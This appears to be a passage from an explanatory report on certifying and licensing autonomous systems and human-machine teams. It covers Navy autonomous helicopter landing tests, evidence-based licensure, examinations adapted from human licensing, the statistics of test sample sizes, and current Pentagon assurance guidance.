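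Small tests are still worth running, because a high rescue rate is much easier to disprove than to prove. If a third of ordinary crews would mishandle a failure, a test with ten crews has a 98 percent chance of including at least one that does. Testing ten airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms would very probably have shown Boeing that its assumption about MCAS was wrong.

### A pilot's decision, made by software

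The US Navy clears an aircraft for flight assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes this clearance as an engineering process for reducing risk, but the qualification of military pilots as largely a matter of trust. A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot vouches for the decisions the pilot will make when something unexpected happens. Costello found no approved way to certify an aircraft that would make those decisions itself.

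Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, examined one such decision: where to land a large helicopter without a prepared site. Navy and Marine pilots check the size and slope of the site, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available engine power. Aurora Flight Sciences, an aircraft developer, had built software that used a laser scanner to choose a landing spot, and installed it in a UH-1 helicopter that flew with a safety pilot on board. The flights were a technology demonstration, but Costello and colleagues later assessed the records as if the Navy were considering a clearance.

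In six staged flights in Virginia, the software made 33 landings with no safety problems. When a tester drove a golf cart onto the landing site, the helicopter broke off its approach and flew away along its escape route. The software then made 46 landings on 15 flights connected with a Marine exercise in the California desert. It landed in what the safety pilot considered a full "brownout," in which the rotor throws up so much dust that the crew can't see the ground.

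But the desert was full of shrubs and tumbleweeds. The software counted anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, so it rejected some sites where the pilot could land. A trained pilot would have known that the air from the rotor would blow many of these plants out of the way. On one flight, Marines in the field needed water, and the safety pilot had to land by hand to deliver it. On another, Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, but the software treated them as an obstruction and chose a different spot.

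Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who qualify helicopter commanders. The officers all agreed that the software was not ready to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots, and the researchers concluded that the Navy would not clear it. Yet none of its decisions in the desert would have been unsafe. It failed mostly by being too cautious, partly because its designers had given it a wide safety margin for the demonstration.

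The safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 79 landings and no safety aborts, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe landings is about 3.7 percent, or one in 27. For the staged flights, the researchers required 25 landings without a safety problem, which would rule out only rates above about 11 percent. The number of safety aborts depended on how the contract defined a valid site. On one staged flight, the pilot took over because the software had picked one spot too close to a road and another too close to people. Both spots met the contract's requirements, so neither counted as a safety abort.

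The helicopter delivered the water with its safety pilot, so the pair might have deserved an approval that the software alone did not. But the flights can't be used to estimate the rescue rate, R, because the safety pilot took over when the software's decisions were poor or overcautious, not dangerous. To measure R, testers would have had to deliberately introduce dangerous decisions.

Costello and colleagues suggest approving an autonomous aircraft based on what it will *not* do. The software could decide freely within set limits on slope, wind and other conditions, and would return to a known behavior when it reached them. This form of run-time assurance could prevent many unsafe landings, but it wouldn't help the software infer why the Marines had put out sandbags.

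### Licensing a team for limited tasks

A driver's license permits a person to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, and it doesn't imply that anyone has proved the driver safe in every situation. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, proposed treating autonomous military systems the same way. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the US government, and were responding to the testing problems that the 2015 working group had set out. Their proposal, evidence-based licensure, works roughly as follows:

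1. The developer makes a specific claim, such as "the aircraft will not hit obstacles," and lists the conditions in which it should hold.
2. The developer collects evidence, which can include mathematical proofs about the design, test results and the system's record in similar conditions.
3. Testers compare the system's behavior with an independent standard of good behavior, which may be a computer program or an expert's judgment. They do this for the operator and the teamwork as well as for the machine.
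4. The developer writes an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.
5. The authority licenses the system for the missions and conditions that the argument supports, and widens the license as evidence accumulates.

The licensee would often be a team of people and machines. Tate writes in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that authorities would sometimes certify only combinations that had been shown to work dependably together.

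Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The authority might first license it for light wind over flat ground. Later it could allow strong wind or obstacles, but not both, and finally the two together. The last step needs its own evidence, since 300 successful flights in strong wind and 300 among obstacles don't show what happens when a gust hits the drone beside a building.

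The authority could also license one operating mode at a time. A team might get permission for close human control first and for more independent operation later, if its record justified that.

The proposal was far from ready to use. Tate and colleagues found few concrete methods for turning evidence into an argument, or for combining approvals of separate modules into approval of the whole system. They also judged existing test methods insufficient for fielding machines that learn.

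### Giving a machine a human examination

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, wrote a 2018 paper on adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) includes a diagram adapted from it, which lists abilities in the order people acquire them: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. For a driver, holding a lane is a skill, stopping at a red light is following a rule, and dealing with a flooded junction takes knowledge and perhaps expertise. Each step is harder to automate than the last, especially when the situation is uncertain. An examination based on these steps could test skills and rules fairly directly, but would need unfamiliar situations to test knowledge and expertise.

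Cummings later argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that a weapon that selects moving or unexpected targets should have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances. People under time pressure make terrible mistakes, as in 1994, when US fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. Cummings therefore doubts that last-minute human control is very meaningful and prefers strict certification beforehand. She also thought that image-recognition systems at the time were far from meeting her standard.

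Even when a machine has a large advantage over people, testers need many trials to show it. If people misidentify 2 percent of targets and a machine misidentifies 1 percent, testers would need roughly 1,800 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. They could also test the person and machine together, which would show whether supervision adds anything.

Passing the same examination may show less about a machine than about a person. Fisher and colleagues note that licensing assumes some human qualities without testing them, such as a pilot's wish to survive, which makes a deliberate crash unlikely. Examiners can also assume that a person who recognizes a stop sign will still recognize it with a few pieces of tape on it. Cummings showed the National Academies workshop an image-recognition system that misread a stop sign altered in this way as a speed-limit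 sign. Anyone adapting a human examination for machines would have to identify such assumptions and test them.

*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines like driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That seems plausible, but a road test is only a handful of trials, and the public might trust a machine that passed one far more than the evidence justified.

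Driving exams don't yet fully test whether people can supervise automation either. Someone who passes in a car without lane centering has not shown that they can supervise a lane-centering system. AAMVA's *Guidelines for Testing Drivers in Vehicles with ADAS*, from the association of North American licensing authorities, describes a need to update manuals, knowledge tests and skills tests for cars with driver assistance.

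### Unknown situations, new software and new crews

No test can include a situation that nobody has thought of. Tate therefore proposes testing the machine's reasons as well as its behavior. If a robot hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to recognize it, lacked the information that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. A machine that consistently acts for the right reasons should cope better with new situations. But those reasons are hard to check in a system trained by machine learning, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that it can be impossible to evaluate such a system's internal algorithm directly.

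Testers can use simulations to search automatically for conditions in which performance changes sharply, then concentrate real trials there. The search is limited by the simulation, so it may miss the same situations that the designers missed. A narrow license reduces how often the team meets such situations, provided that someone or something can detect when the team is leaving the licensed conditions.

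Software updates can invalidate evidence that was sound when testers collected it. Tate and colleagues would require a new license after such changes, but few developers could repeat 24,000 hours of trials for each update. A shorter test can at least catch a large decline. If an update raises the miss rate from 1 to 10 percent, 30 trials have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one miss. But a pair whose miss rate is still 1 percent would also miss at least once in about 26 percent of such tests, so a single miss should lead to more trials before anyone withdraws the license. If the decline is real, the authority can narrow the license or the operators can go back to the old version.

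Crews change too. With 50 operators and four software versions, there are 200 pairs, and testing each pair 300 times for a single type of failure would take 60,000 trials. An authority could instead license the machine for use by anyone who meets a training standard. It would test a random sample of those operators thoroughly and give everyone a shorter check each year, as pilots get now. This would support a claim about the average operator, but some individuals would be worse than average, and the annual check would identify only the worst of them.

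Much of the evidence would have to come from the system in use. Tate and colleagues suggest comparing its decisions during operation with the standard of good behavior, and recalling the system if its decisions move further from that standard. Granting permissions in stages helps because each stage produces data for the next, although experience in fair weather can't justify permission to operate in storms.

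Monitoring of this kind is especially practical for remote assistance. A company with 70 agents could send each agent one test question a day with a known answer, such as whether a school bus in a video has its signals on, and have 350 results after five days. These would be somewhat less informative than 350 independent trials, and agents might learn to recognize the tests, but the company would have a current estimate of how often its agents are wrong. A crew that handles a dangerous failure once in several years could collect results that quickly only in a simulator.

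### What does the US military do now?

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called in March for a rigorous framework for assuring military AI and autonomous systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon's guidebook followed in September, and several of its recommendations resemble evidence-based licensure. It describes "task-based certification," in which a machine qualifies for one task at a time, like a trainee, and authorities withhold permission for tasks where they lack proof that it can be trusted. Testing continues after the machine enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are rare. Dedicated teams also try to make the machine fail.

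For machines that act by themselves while a person supervises, the guidebook recommends testing whether the machine detects anomalies and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. Together, these tests come close to the joint test that an authority would need before counting on the supervisor to step in when the machine fails.

But this is guidance, not a directive, so it can't require a program to demonstrate a particular rescue rate. Ten years after the 2015 working group asked for testing that took account of operators, the department admits that its measures of human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. Current measures rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners, and tools for applying human performance standards are still in development.

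The guidebook also excludes the automation of tasks in human-operated systems, so it does not cover much of the ordinary automation on piloted aircraft. The 2015 working group's warning about brittleness, however, covered piloted aircraft too. The military's general safety standard still applies to that automation, but it allows analysis in place of trials with operators.

Analysis that covers the operator and the machine together can still find many safety problems. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. Before the flight tests, a team of experts examined how people, software and aircraft would control one another and exchange information. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures.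 Some of the issues were in the handover between software and operator, including ambiguous procedures and a maneuver that was meant to return control safely to a person but may have been unsafe.
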